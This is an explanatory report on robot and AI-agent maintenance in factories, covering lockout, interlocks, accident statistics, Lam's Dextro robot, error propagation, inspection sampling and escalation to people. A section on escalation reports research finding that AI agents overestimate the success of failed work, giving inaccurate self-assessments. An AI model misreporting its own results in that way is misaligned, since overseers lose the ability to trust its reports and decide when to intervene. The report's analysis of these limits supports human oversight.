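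The revision is defensible because modern safety controls can detect many of their own faults, and because a worker who has to lock out a whole robot cell for a two-minute job may be tempted to skip the locks. But a technician can't inspect the state of a safety controller directly, as they can by looking at a padlock and pulling on it, and must rely on indicators that may be wrong. In automated maintenance, the safety of this approach will depend largely on whether an agent, or an attacker on the agent's network, could change the setting that counts as isolation.

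### Guard interlocks and emergency stops

A guard interlock, which stops a machine when somebody opens a gate or cover, works even if the technician has forgotten every other precaution. However, it may protect people only while the gate is open. If a colleague closes the gate behind a technician, the machine may be ready to start with the technician inside. Some robot cells therefore use a key that the technician has to remove to open the gate and then carries into the cell. The robot cannot restart without the key.

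Interlocks also fail when people bypass them. In July 2024, a frontline supervisor at a GE Appliances factory in Decatur, Alabama, died after getting caught in running machinery. Manufacturing Dive reported that OSHA found the company had allowed workers to bypass the machines' safety doors.

An emergency stop is for dangers that somebody notices in time. It cuts power to a machine's moving parts, either at once or after braking them, but it does not isolate the machine. Some parts may still be live, and another person can release the button, although under international standards releasing it must not restart the machine. A stop button in a distant control room also depends on a camera view and a network connection, so it cannot replace one within the technician's reach.

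The safe way to stop a machine depends on the machine. A robot arm needs brakes that hold it up when the power fails, and a humanoid robot such as Atlas may fall over if it loses power while standing. ISO, the international standards body, has begun work on a separate standard for robots that have to balance actively.

### What changes when a robot does the work

A robot can't be injured, so a plant can accept some risks to it that would be unacceptable for a technician. The US rule covers work that could harm employees, so its plain wording may not cover a robot working alone behind a locked fence. Some isolation is still necessary because process gas from an open pump, for example, could reach people elsewhere in the building.

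Robots could make repairs safer when the machine being repaired needs power partway through, perhaps to turn a rotor a few degrees so that two parts line up. Under the OSHA rule, workers must first clear away their tools and move out of danger. They then remove the locks, power the machine for as long as the test or positioning takes, and isolate it again before continuing. A robot could do the powered step with everyone outside the fence.

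The danger is greatest when a person goes in to help. Anyone who enters needs protection from both the pump and the robot, because isolating one does not stop the other. One agent may also control both machines. If it wrongly concludes that the repair is complete, it could start the pump for a test while the technician is still holding the rotor.

### A robot, a technician and a remote reset

Suppose a robot arm is changing the pump's bearings in a fenced bay. A technician has isolated the pump and locked the keys in a box. The robot's wrench jams on a bolt, the robot stops, and the technician goes in to free it. Meanwhile, a remote system, perhaps the agent or the robot maker's support software, tries to clear the fault. The table shows which protection has to prevent a restart at each moment.

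| Moment | What could move | What must prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot works alone | The robot, as intended; the pump, by mistake | The locked gate keeps people away from the robot. The isolation locks keep the pump off. |
| The wrench jams | The robot, if it tries again | The locked gate. A remote retry is acceptable because nobody is inside. |
| The technician opens the gate | The robot | The gate interlock, which cuts power to the robot's motors without using the agent. |
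| The technician frees the wrench | The robot; a raised arm; tension in the wrench; the pump | The technician's own locks on the robot's disconnect switch and the pump's key box, plus a support under the arm. |
| The remote system clears the fault | The robot, if it still has power | The same lock on the robot's disconnect switch. The reset changes only a message on a screen. |
| The technician leaves | The robot | The technician's lock until everyone is out, then a reset by hand outside the gate. |
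| The robot resumes | The robot, as intended; the pump, by mistake | The locked gate and the pump's isolation locks. |

The remote reset is dangerous because it may happen just as the technician frees the wrench. The sensor that reported the jam then returns to normal, and the remote system records the fault as cleared and may continue the job. If the fault was the only thing keeping the robot still, the robot will start moving when the wrench comes free.

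ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, separates resetting the protection from starting the machine. Someone has to reset the protection deliberately, from outside the danger zone and with a good view of it. The reset must not cause any movement by itself. It only allows the control system to accept a separate start command, which could come from the agent.

If the wrench will not come free unless the robot moves slightly, the robot's lock has to come off and the robot needs power with a person beside it. The pump stays isolated throughout. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires the robot to move slowly under this kind of manual control, normally no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the technician holds a switch halfway in. Letting go or squeezing hard stops it. While the technician has control, no other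 source, including the remote system, may start a movement.

### Why safety functions stay separate from the agent

Most of the separation between safety functions and other software comes from three standards. ISO 10218:2025, which replaced the 2011 edition, covers the robot in Part 1 and the complete robot cell in Part 2. It sets requirements for individual safety functions, includes guidance on robots that share a space with people, and addresses cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

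ISO 13849 grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, from performance level a (the lowest) to e. The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A gate around a powerful robot may need level d if people seldom enter but could not avoid the arm. Level d allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million, or one in roughly 114 to 1,140 years for a gate in constant use. A company with 500 such gates could have up to four dangerous failures a year, although most would injure nobody because no one would be relying on the gate at that moment.

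IEC 61508 is the more general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, and the second corresponds roughly to performance level d. It also covers design mistakes, which do not occur at random the way failures from worn-out parts do. Developers have to control these mistakes through methods such as traceable requirements, reviews and testing.

A maintenance agent based on a language model would have difficulty meeting these requirements. Its developers cannot list all the ways it might fail, and its answer can change with the wording of a work order. As with approval records, a run without errors would not be enough to show that the agent is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one dangerous error per million hours would take about three million hours without such an error, or 342 years on one machine.

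Separation also prevents one mistake from compromising both the work and its protection. If a gate interlock depends on the agent's conclusion that the bay is empty, it will fail when the agent is wrong and someone is inside. An independent switch on the gate avoids this failure because it does not use the agent's conclusion.

The agent can receive information from the safety system without having the ability to change that system. For example, it might read that the gate is open and explain the delay to the supervisor. It can also request a stop, since an unnecessary stop is usually safe if the machine has a good safe state. But the ban on bypassing interlocks should also cover releasing a stop or changing a speed limit. The same restriction should apply to the validator, which is not a safety function.

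### AI in safety functions

The strict separation has a drawback. A light curtain stops a robot whenever anything breaks the beam, while a camera with image-recognition software might tell a hand from a hose and track a person behind the pump. Machine learning could therefore protect people in situations that simple sensors handle badly.

Guidance on such uses is still limited. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three higher safety integrity levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses how developers might use AI in or around safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would go further. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.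 CISA and ASD's ACSC advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

For now, the most defensible use of a camera that detects people is as an extra layer that can stop a machine but never permit it to run. If the camera misses a technician, the gate interlock and the lock still work. The plant loses a few minutes if the camera mistakes a hose for a hand, but too many false stops would be a safety problem because people might start to bypass the system.

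### Robot accident statistics

The available accident records concern people working on or near robots. The use of robots to service other machines is too new and rare to have produced useful safety statistics. The accident records are still relevant to the technician in the pump example, who has to enter a robot's workspace.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person who died.

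At least 24 of the 41 deaths (58.5%) happened during robot maintenance. The records include the task for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of them the worker was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People may not bother with a lock for such short interruptions. Layne describes an earlier case in which a laser-guided forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

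The share of deaths involving maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. This may only reflect better records, because later descriptions were longer and more detailed. Layne also thinks his search missed some deaths. An earlier count by his institute, cited in Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is 20 more in a shorter period. The total depends on the method and on what counts as a robot. Neither count gives a risk per hour of maintenance, since nobody recorded how many hours people spent working on robots.

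Later studies cover injuries more fully than deaths. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly broke people's legs and feet. An inspection robot can therefore endanger anyone working on its route. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, more than 95% of them in manufacturing.

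*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, the largest set of US robot injury records. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but the study had no comparison group to test this. The robot's power was off in 28% of the claims that recorded whether it was on. Some claims were for falls or for strains from lifting robot parts, so isolation prevents only some injuries from robot maintenance.

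### The death at Ajin USA

Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, died the morning after a robot struck her at Ajin USA's car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, in June 2016. She had worked there for about three months. According to the judge's findings in the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission case *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, which draw partly on security video, a sensor fault had stopped a machine in a fenced robot cell. Two supervisors and several other employees went in to deal with it, and Elsea followed. She was standing about half a metre from her supervisor when a robot arm started and crushed her against another machine.

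Ajin had a written procedure that should have prevented this. An interlock shut off the robots when someone opened the cell's gate, and everyone who entered was supposed to hang a personal lock that kept the gate open. Nobody had hung one. The sensor that Elsea was trying to clear also had no light curtain protecting it. When the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, it admitted that the robot could not have started if the workers had followed the lockout procedure.

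People at the plant routinely entered robot cells without locks. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers did so at least five times in front of supervisors, and supervisors did so twice, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Managers had received email warnings about the problem since October 2014, including one the month before the accident that nobody was strictly enforcing the rule.

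Automated maintenance could make such entries more common if robots often need help with jammed tools or dirty sensors. A written procedure and a trained supervisor will not be enough if skipping the lock has become a habit. Inspections may not reveal the habit if workers know the inspectors are there. An OSHA inspector toured the Ajin plant three months before Elsea's death and saw nobody break the lockout procedure, but workers later testified that supervisors had told them about the inspectors' presence. A plant would learn more by comparing gate openings with the locks visible on camera during an ordinary night shift.

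## Carrying out the repair and testing the result

The repair can begin once the locks are on and the stored energy has been released. In most factories a technician does it by hand. The main published exception is Dextro, a robot that the American equipment maker Lam Research sells for servicing its own chip-making tools.

### Dextro at work

Lam's etch tools use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut fine patterns into wafers inside a vacuum chamber. The plasma also wears away parts near the wafer and leaves polymer on the chamber walls, so the chambers need regular service. According to Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, Dextro is a cart carrying a robot arm that can reach 850 millimetres and lift 5 kilograms. Someone guides the cart to the tool and docks it, and a technician or engineer then operates it remotely. At its launch,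 it did three jobs:

- Fitting consumable parts. The robot installs and compresses parts that wear out. Their exact position affects etching at the edge of the wafer.
- Tightening vacuum-seal bolts. Bolts outside their specification can let the chamber's temperature drift, which may spoil chips or stop the tool.
- Cleaning the chamber walls. The robot removes polymer without anyone dismantling the lower chamber. People who do this by hand need heavy breathing protection.

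Lam says its Dextro robot fits consumables more than twice as accurately as a person, and that technicians tightening bolts by hand have an error rate of up to 5%. The robot takes up to 30 minutes per job, including docking, and a technician takes two to four times as long. One robot can service up to 100 chambers a month. At that rate, it would save 50 to 150 hours of downtime a month if every job took the full 30 minutes.

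The error rate is hard to interpret because Lam has not said whether it means 5% of bolts or 5% of jobs. It is a maximum, though Plant Services reported it as a flat 5%. If a chamber has 12 bolts, a 5% rate per bolt would leave at least one bad bolt in 46% of manual services, compared with one in 20 if the rate is per job. Lam gave no matching rate for the robot. The claim of "sub-micron precision" is also puzzling, because the arm is a standard UR5e, which its maker, Universal Robots, rates as repeatable to 30 microns. Any finer precision would have to come from the tool on the end of the arm.

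No independent measurement of Dextro's work appears to be public. A Samsung vice president praises its "error-free maintenance" in Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*, but gives no data. Nimish (2025), in *First of Its Kind*, reprints a promotional interview with the robot, in which "Dextro" claims to adapt its cleaning to each chamber's polymer. The interview doesn't explain how much of that adapting the operator does.

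Newer company statements are mostly about growth. Dextro covered eight types of Lam tool by the March quarter of 2026, up from six a quarter earlier, and Lam said that customers were getting more output and sometimes better yield, but gave no figures (JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026)). On the next quarter's call, chief executive Tim Archer said the number of maintenance tasks that Lam could automate had doubled since January, and he called the rollout "very early" (Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026)). He has a commercial interest in the rollout because he counts robotic maintenance among the services that improve Lam's profitability, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*. The statements are decent evidence that chipmakers are buying the robot, but they contain no information on how often its work is faulty.

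When the Dextro robot is used, a technician still brings the cart, runs the job and deals with anything unexpected. Someone also has to take the chamber out of production, make it safe and decide when it can run again. In the four-stage model of automation, Dextro automates part of the last stage, carrying out the action, while people still choose the action.

### Why some repairs suit a robot

Dextro's jobs are unusually predictable. Docking puts the arm in a known position relative to the chamber, and each chamber of a given type has the same bolts in the same places. The new parts are clean and undamaged. A measurement, such as a torque or a compressed height, usually shows whether the job succeeded, and the job recurs often enough to justify programming the arm to do it.

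Changing the bearings in the vacuum pump has few of these advantages. A bolt that has spent three years beside a hot exhaust may have seized, and nobody can look up the force needed to free it. A technician applies oil, warms the joint and feels whether the bolt is starting to turn or shear. A robot can measure the torque, but the reading may be the same in both cases until it is too late to save the bolt.

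Repairs can also uncover hidden damage. A technician sent to replace a pump's bearings may lift the cover and find a scored shaft that would ruin new bearings within weeks. Someone has to decide whether to polish the shaft, replace it or swap the whole pump. A robot programmed for the original job has no step for this decision.

Cables and hoses are awkward for robots because they never hang the same way twice. A technician can push a cable aside with a forearm and reach behind it, but a robot has to find the cable, move it without straining the connector, and make sure it hasn't dropped back into the way. Many covers and fasteners are also in spaces that fit a human hand and a spanner but not a robot's wrist. A fab's vacuum pump can weigh several hundred kilograms, so swapping one requires lifting equipment rather than a robot arm that can lift only 5 kilograms.

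### Redesigning machines for robots

Since much of the difficulty comes from the machine being repaired, some engineers, including Diego Galar in Maintworld's *The Last Technician*, argue for changing the machine. He writes that robots have become common in inspection but rarely intervene, because technicians have to compensate for the equipment's flaws by changing posture, improvising tools and working around undocumented modifications. He adds that a maintainability standard published in 2025 doesn't specify who performs the maintenance, so it is implicitly written for people.

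Galar wants equipment to be "legible" as well as accessible. Each component should be identifiable without context, and sensors should be able to read its state. A vacuum pump built this way might have one size of bolt throughout, bolts that stay attached to the cover, guide pins that steer a new part into place, and a single coupling for gas and water. Matt markings would also help, since reflective surfaces can blind a camera.

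Galar gives no data in the essay and goes too far in claiming that a task which is difficult to do by remote control will be impossible to automate safely. Remote operators often struggle because they can't feel what the robot is touching, and a robot with a force sensor may do some of those tasks better alone, probably including pressing a part evenly into a recess. The rule works better as a warning about jobs that are difficult because nobody knows what is inside the machine.

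Redesign is easiest for a company like Lam, which makes both the robot and the tools it services. A plant with equipment from 20 suppliers can't redesign any of it, and its existing machines may stay in use for decades. STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, is instead trying to fit robots to its existing factories. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe* reports that the company expects to bring in more than 100 humanoid robots over the next few years, including in fabs designed decades ago that would be expensive to rebuild. The robot it demonstrated loads wafer carriers into a machine. This is production work with a standard container, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether a humanoid could repair the machine.

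Samsung's robot team reportedly needs standard procedures before it can deploy anything, and these cost less than new machines. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs are easier to automate than the unstructured places where general-purpose humanoids must work, because a fab's routes and equipment are fixed. The hard part is writing down what technicians do without thinking, such as wiping a sealing surface before fitting a gasket, because the robot will skip any step missing from the procedure on every job.

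### Faults caused by maintenance

Maintenance sometimes introduces a fault into a healthy machine. A technician may leave a bolt loose, forget a seal, fit a part backwards or let dirt into a bearing. Factories publish very little about how often this happens, so the better-known evidence comes from aviation.

In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), the United Airlines engineers Nowlan and Heap reported that 68% of the aircraft components they studied were most likely to fail when new or freshly overhauled, after which the risk fell and stayed fairly level. Some of those early failures came from manufacturing defects, so 68% is not a rate of maintenance errors. In 1996, Rankin and Allen of Boeing estimated that maintenance errors caused 20 to 30% of in-flight engine shutdowns. This estimate does not give the chance that any one maintenance job goes wrong.

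A factory can estimate the chance that a service causes an early failure by comparing its failure records for the week after a scheduled service with those for an ordinary week. Suppose 0.2% of machines fail in an ordinary week and 1.5% fail in the week after service. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, so 1,000 services a year would cause about 13 early failures. The factory should leave out machines that were serviced because they were already failing, since they would inflate the estimate. The comparison would also miss slower damage, such as a bearing that fails after two months.

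### One wrong value, many machines

Robots should make fewer random slips than people, but they can repeat the same mistake. If technicians get 5% of jobs wrong, a plant that services 100 chambers a month has about five bad services, probably with different faults. If a robot does the work instead, one wrong setting can affect every chamber. For example, an engineer might misread the correct torque of 20 newton-metres as 20 foot-pounds and enter the converted value, 27 newton-metres. The robot would then overtighten every bolt by about a third, and by the end of the month all 100 chambers would have the fault.

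The robot may still be better on average. If the chance of such an error is 2% in any month, the expected number of bad services is two a month, compared with five for the technicians. But a plant can redo five chambers without much trouble, while having to redo 100 at once could stop production. If ten robots ran the same program, the error would affect 1,000 chambers.

Repeated errors also reduce the protection that backup equipment provides. Suppose a service has a 2% chance of leaving a pump faulty. A pump and its standby will both be faulty after one in 2,500 pairs of services if the errors are independent, but after one in 50 if the same wrong value causes both errors.

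People can also repeat an error. In May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to the Bahamas lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had fitted a part to each engine without its rubber seals. A brief leak check had found nothing. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. US rules for twin-engine jets on long routes away from airports now restrict similar work on both engines during one maintenance visit. Similarly, after a robot services a pump, a factory could wait until that pump has run for several weeks before letting the same version of the robot's program service the standby.

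Repeated errors are at least easier to trace and correct than a single loose bolt, which the technician who left it probably doesn't know about. If the plant records which program serviced which chamber, it can list all the affected machines in minutes and fix the value once.

### Measuring the work

The earliest chance to catch an error is during the repair. A robot can record both the torque on a bolt and the angle through which it turns. A cross-threaded bolt reaches the target torque after too little rotation, while a stripped one keeps turning without reaching it. In either case, the robot can stop and leave the bolt for a technician.

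Torque is only an indirect measure of how tightly a bolt holds a joint together. The usual approximation is:

T = K·d·F

Here T is the torque, d is the bolt's diameter, F is the clamping force and K is a factor that depends mainly on friction. With K at 0.20, a torque of 20 newton-metres on an 8-millimetre bolt gives a clamping force of 12,500 newtons. If stray lubricant lowers K to 0.15, the same torque gives about 16,700 newtons, a third more than the designer intended, but the robot's record would still show the target torque of 20 newton-metres.

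The record would also look perfect if the robot's torque sensor were wrong. If the sensor reads 10% high, the robot stops at about 18 newton-metres and logs 20. A plant therefore needs to test the robot with an instrument it does not control. For example, a technician could have the arm tighten a bolt on a separate test rig once a week. A robot servicing 100 chambers a month could then get no more than about 23 wrong before the next check.

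For a vacuum chamber, the tool's own pressure gauge can provide another independent test. After the repair, the pump empties the chamber, a valve closes, and the gauge shows how quickly the pressure rises:

leak rate = volume × pressure rise ÷ time

In a 50-litre chamber, a pressure rise of 0.3 pascals in five minutes corresponds to 0.05 pascal-litres per second, which the plant compares with the tool's limit. The shape of the pressure curve also helps distinguish a leak, which raises the pressure at a steady rate, from moisture coming off freshly cleaned walls, which raises it quickly at first and then more slowly.

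A repair can pass the leak test and still be faulty. A consumable ring that sits slightly too high may not affect the vacuum, but it can change the etching at the wafer's edge. Finding that fault takes a test wafer and a separate measuring tool. The person who sets the test limits should take them from the equipment maker's specification, not from the robot's program. If an engineer enters the same wrong value in both the program and the test, the test will not detect the error.

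### Introducing a new procedure slowly

Some errors pass every test done on the day of the repair. If an overtightened seal takes three weeks to leak, a robot that switches to the faulty program all at once will have serviced about 70 chambers before the first one leaks.

Introducing the new program in stages limits this damage. The plant tries it on a spare chamber, then on one production chamber, then on five, and waits after each stage. How long it waits should depend on how long the likely faults take to appear. In the example, completing all three stages in three days would have revealed nothing, while waiting four weeks after the first five chambers would have limited the leaks to five.

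Most chambers have to wait a month or more to benefit, and the plant has to keep track of two procedures in the meantime. Waiting makes little sense when the new program corrects a known error in the old one, but it is probably worthwhile for new jobs. Lam doubled Dextro's tasks in about half a year, a pace that implies many new jobs to introduce.

### Inspecting a sample

Once a procedure is in general use, technicians can inspect some of the finished jobs. If a share p of all jobs is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen jobs are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a defect rate of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less, so:

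n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 5% of jobs are defective, the chance that 58 inspected jobs are all good is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%. With 59 jobs it falls to 4.8%, so 59 are needed to bring it below 5%. Dividing 3 by the defect rate gives approximately the number needed. The table shows how this number grows as the defect rate falls, and how long the inspections would take if technicians checked 20 of one robot's 100 jobs each month.

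| Defect rate to rule out | Good jobs needed, with none bad | Time at 20 inspections a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 5% | 59 | 3 months |
| 1% | 299 | 15 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12½ years |

The count, like an agent's approval record, should start again after a change, such as an updated program, a different gripper or seals from another supplier. Ruling out a 1% defect rate takes 15 months, so a plant may never finish before something changes.

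A single bad job doesn't prove that the procedure is poor. Even if the true defect rate is 1%, a sample of 59 jobs has a 45% chance of including at least one bad job. A plan that allows for one bad job needs 93 inspections to show with the same 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 5%. The plant should choose between the two plans beforehand, because extending the sample after a bad result lowers the confidence below 95%.

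Inspectors also miss defects. If they notice only 80% of defective jobs, ruling out a 5% defect rate takes 74 good results instead of 59. Inspection can also cause faults, because opening a chamber breaks the seal the robot has just made. Where possible, the technician should inspect the work before the robot closes the chamber.

Random sampling is an unreliable way to catch an error that affects only one type of machine. Suppose the robot uses the wrong torque for an older chamber design, and five of the 100 chambers have that design. A random sample of 20 chambers would miss all five 32% of the time. Checking the first job on each design would find the error at once. The plant needs to check the first job whenever the program or the type of machine changes, and also to inspect a random sample for faults that nobody expected.

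### Returning the machine to service

The person who accepts the test results should understand the machine and have the authority to keep it out of production, and should not have operated the robot or written its program. In a fab, this might be the engineer responsible for the etch tools. A production manager alone is a poor choice, because a manager with late orders has a strong reason to accept a doubtful result.

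For routine jobs with a good record, a program can release the machine under a rule that an engineer has approved. The rule might require a leak rate below the limit, every bolt within its torque and angle range, and a normal result from a test wafer. A person should make the decision if the procedure is new, the robot stopped partway, or a technician found something that was not in the work order.

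For the vacuum pump, the engineer should see:

- what the technician found inside, including a photograph of the old bearings
- the work done, with the part numbers and the version of any robot program
- the results of the independent tests next to their limits, including any failed attempts
- confirmation from a person that all tools are out, the covers and guards are back, and each worker has removed their own lock
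- any alarm limits or settings that somebody changed for the repair.

The photograph lets the engineer check the diagnosis, which was a guess until the pump was opened. If the old bearings look healthy, the original fault may still be present. New bearings would not fix a blocked exhaust, for example. In that case the engineer should keep the pump out of service even if it passes every test.

Failed attempts matter because a faulty machine is much more likely to pass a test if the test is repeated until it does. A faulty chamber with a 20% chance of passing a leak test has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. An engineer who sees only the passing result would have no reason to doubt it.

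The engineer can also release the machine with conditions. The new pump could run for an hour without wafers, and the machine could then process one batch that the plant holds back until someone has measured it. For the first few weeks, the monitoring software could use tighter vibration limits based on the new pump's own readings. If another pump serviced with the same program fails during that time, the plant should take this one out of service and check it too.

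## Handing a failed job to a person

Some repairs stop before they can be tested. A bolt shears, two sensors give conflicting readings, or the agent uses up its permitted attempts, and the automation must hand the job to a person with more authority or skill. Engineers call this escalation. Plants set approval gates in advance, but an escalation can come at any hour and at any stage, sometimes with the machine half dismantled. Most public evidence on escalation comes from driverless taxis, warehouses, customer service and software, not from factories.

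### What should trigger a call

| Trigger | Example from the pump job | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent rates worn bearings at 55% and a blocked exhaust at 40% | The agent, or a record of its past accuracy |
| Irreversible step | The next step is to disconnect a gas line | A list of actions that engineers have classified |
| Cost above the limit | Stopping now would scrap an expensive batch | Production and parts records |
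| Repeated failed attempts | The robot has tried three times to loosen one bolt | A counter |
| Disagreement between sensors | The motor drive reports a stopped rotor, but the pump is still vibrating | A program that compares readings |
| A person nearby | Someone has opened the gate to the bay | The safety system |

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines the first three triggers in a simple rule:

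escalate if confidence < threshold, or the action is irreversible, or cost > limit

Any one condition is enough to require a call to a person. An agent with a 99% confidence score for its diagnosis must still call someone before it disconnects a gas line. If a plant averaged the conditions into a single score instead, high confidence could outweigh the danger.

A plant can add repeated failures and sensor disagreement to the rule in the same way. When a person is nearby, a safety function should stop the robot without waiting for the agent to call anyone.

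Every added trigger produces more calls. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for passing work between people and software agents, treats the agents' refusal rate as useful information. A high rate may mean that the agents lack tools or knowledge, or that somebody has set their limits badly.

### Setting the confidence threshold

The costs of asking and of being wrong suggest where to set the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that for an agent with accurate confidence figures, the cheapest threshold is:

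threshold = 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a wrong action)

In the earlier approval example, asking a person cost about $2,050 and a wrong repair cost $200,000. The agent should therefore ask unless it is at least 99% sure that the repair is right.

This calculation assumes that the person gives the right answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has a similar formula for a junior software agent that can hand its task to a senior one, but it replaces the 1 with the helper's chance of being right. If the on-call technician would be right 90% of the time, the pump threshold falls to 89%. The formula also counts the cost of the remaining work, which raises the threshold early in a job, so an agent should hand over its task more readily at the start than near the end.

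### Why an agent's own confidence is a weak trigger

Both formulas need an accurate confidence estimate, but agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 100 software tasks and asked reviewing agents built on the same models to estimate the chance that each attempt had succeeded.

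| Model | Actual success | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

In these reviews, 72% of the failed attempts received an estimate of 70% or more. A rule to call a person only when the estimate fell below 70% would have missed most of the failures.

Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts, but it fell about as much in successes as in failures, so doubts that arose partway through the work were no better as a warning. Telling the reviewing agent to look for faults, instead of asking whether the work was correct, helped more. It cut the share of failures with high estimates from 72% to 45%. A plant could similarly have a second agent argue against each diagnosis, although 45% is still a large share.

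The results may not apply to pumps, and newer models may judge themselves more accurately. But overconfidence also appears outside that one set of coding tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with each of three methods for obtaining its confidence estimate.

Models also differ in how readily they ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act on its own as to ask for help when that accuracy was about 53%, compared with 91% for GPT-5-nano. A plant that replaced one model with another could therefore get many more night calls, or almost none, even if its machines hadn't changed.

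A figure from outside the agent, such as its measured success rate on similar repairs, is more useful than the agent's assessment of its own work. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to weigh a supplied accuracy figure against the costs, it made the right choice almost every time. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time. Failed attempts and conflicting sensor readings are also useful triggers for handing the job to a person, because neither depends on the agent's self-assessment.

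### While nobody answers

Every call for help needs a time limit and a default, meaning the action that the automation takes if nobody answers. The limit depends on the fault:

time to answer = time until harm − time needed to reach a safe state − safety margin

Suppose a pump might seize in 90 minutes, and it takes 20 minutes to empty the chamber and stop the pump. With a 30-minute margin, a person has 40 minutes to respond. In *The Future of Maintenance*, Schomaker, Albano and colleagues likewise argue that each type of malfunction needs its own reporting deadline, so that the system can avoid the problem or reach a safe state.

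In one CHAP example, an agent asks a person to choose between options and uses a preset answer if the person does not reply in time. Any such default has to be an action the automation may already take without permission. A default is reasonable for a choice that someone can reverse, such as which standby pump to start, but the automation should never treat silence as approval to open a pump.

The default also has to work without the person who failed to answer. Many driverless cars move to a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling off the road, if they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without help. A maintenance robot has the same problem if its default is to retreat and its gripper is stuck.

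At some sites the default has to last a long time. The trade magazine Offshore describes an inspection robot that Shell put on an unmanned platform 175 kilometres out to sea in 2024. The platform had no workshop or resident maintenance staff, so any intervention meant sending people offshore.

A remote reviewer can also give a wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject such advice. In a factory, the validator should check a remote reviewer's instructions the same way it checks the agent's proposals, and refer any conflict to someone who can see the machine.

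### Stopping, holding or running at reduced output

| Option | Where it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and cut the power | A vacuum pump whose chamber is empty and free of process gas | The machine was removing heat or gas, or supporting a load |
| Hold position with the power on | A robot arm supporting a heavy cover | A power or control failure ends the hold, and people cannot safely work underneath |
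| Run at reduced output | A worn pump that can still deliver enough flow at low speed | The wear continues, and the diagnosis may be wrong |

Stopping is often the best default, but not for every machine. In the reactor described earlier, stopping the cooling pump to save its bearings would raise the temperature by one degree every 80 seconds, taking it from 75°C to its 80°C limit in less than seven minutes. The control system should start a standby pump or shut down the reaction before it stops the worn pump.

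The vacuum pump needs a similar sequence. If it stops while process gas is still flowing, the gas may build up in the chamber, so the controller should close the gas supply and purge the chamber before stopping the pump.

A stopped machine can also get in the way of others. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of the cars were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

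Waiting for a person was probably a reasonable default for one car at one junction, but it worked badly when many cars did it at once. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back in waves.

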